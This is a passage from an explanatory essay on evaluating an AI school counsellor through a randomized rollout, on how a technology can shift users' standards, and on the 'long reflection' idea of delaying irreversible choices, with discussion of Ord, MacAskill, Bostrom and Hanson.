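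Because a draw decided which families used the counsellor and which waited, the waiting families show roughly what the others would have thought without it. Using the counsellor therefore probably accounts for most of the 25-point gap. If families had chosen for themselves, the gap would be hard to interpret, since people who already liked AI would have signed up. The draw largely removes that problem. On this estimate, using the counsellor added about 20 points (80% of 25) to the whole vote. The waiting families' 40% is also close to the earlier 42%, which suggests that news and advertising changed little over the year.

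The comparison could still be wrong in either direction. Waiting families may resent the delay and rate the counsellor lower, or they may hear good reports from friends at other schools and view it more favourably.

Random rollout can't show which group has the better standard. The families with the counsellor may have learned something about it that the others could not know, or they may have come to want something different. To help tell these apart, the council can repeat its questions about speed, confidentiality and human contact. If users now give less weight to human contact than they did before, while waiting families give it the same weight, the users' standard has changed.

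A change in people's standards is not necessarily for the worse, because they may learn from experience that they had overvalued something. For example, a parent who had insisted on a human counsellor might reconsider after her daughter finally tells an AI about being bullied. The minipublic can discuss whether users still endorse the change after seeing the figures, but it cannot settle the matter with statistics.

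The council could require a majority in both groups before it makes the counsellor permanent. With these results the proposal would fail, and the council might extend the trial for another year. This rule gives the waiting families a veto, although they are only a fifth of the voters and know the least about the system. The rule is easier to defend for a decision that is hard to reverse than for a contract that ends next summer. For an ordinary renewal, publishing both results and letting the overall majority decide may be enough.

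### Delaying choices that are hard to undo

The same reasoning applies to choices much larger than a school contract. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then take time to work out what sort of future is best before making irreversible changes. He calls this second stage the long reflection. William MacAskill, who helped develop the idea, writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that anything like a full long reflection is unlikely to happen, but he treats it as an ideal that societies can try to approximate by keeping their options open.

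If a technology can change the standard people judge it by, a society that makes permanent choices soon after adopting it may lock in a standard that would have changed again within a generation. Waiting gives people time to notice what they have lost and to hear from others who lived differently. The delay can be longer for choices that are harder to reverse. A council could try an AI counsellor for a year with little debate, but it should think much longer before closing the course that trains human counsellors.

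No deliberation is free of technology, so no group can serve as a neutral judge. Television, phones and probably chatbots had helped shape the views of the parents who voted 42% before the trial. A long reflection would last through many new technologies, and people would surely use AI to conduct it. Comparing groups is still useful, because groups that different technologies have influenced can notice different things. The waiting families matter because they can still notice things that families in the trial may miss.

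Delay can also do harm. If the AI counsellor would have helped five pupils in serious trouble at each school whom the staff had missed, a year's wait at ten schools leaves 50 pupils without that help. If it would have given dangerous advice to 50 pupils, the wait protects them. The council makes some schools wait because it does not know at the start which is true.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety matters far more than speed for humanity's long-term future. The resources that could support future lives will last for billions of years, so he estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His estimate assumes a utilitarian view that counts possible future lives as much as present ones. A patient who needs a treatment that AI might discover this decade has good reason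 to give the delay more weight.

The hardest objection to answer is that the long reflection would give someone the power to decide which choices count as irreversible, who may take part, and when it is over. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that preventing everyone from making irreversible changes would take something like a world government, which might then prevent change indefinitely. If only some countries paused, the others would be free to make the permanent choices.

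In the school system, the equivalent power belongs to the people who write the criteria, pick the examiners and edit the evidence. A council can limit it by drawing names in public, giving supporters and opponents equal places on the team, and publishing what the team rejected. The fixed end date also helps, because no official has to risk cancelling a popular system. But anyone who can delay the renewal vote can then end the programme without persuading anyone that it should end, so the council should fix the date of that vote too.
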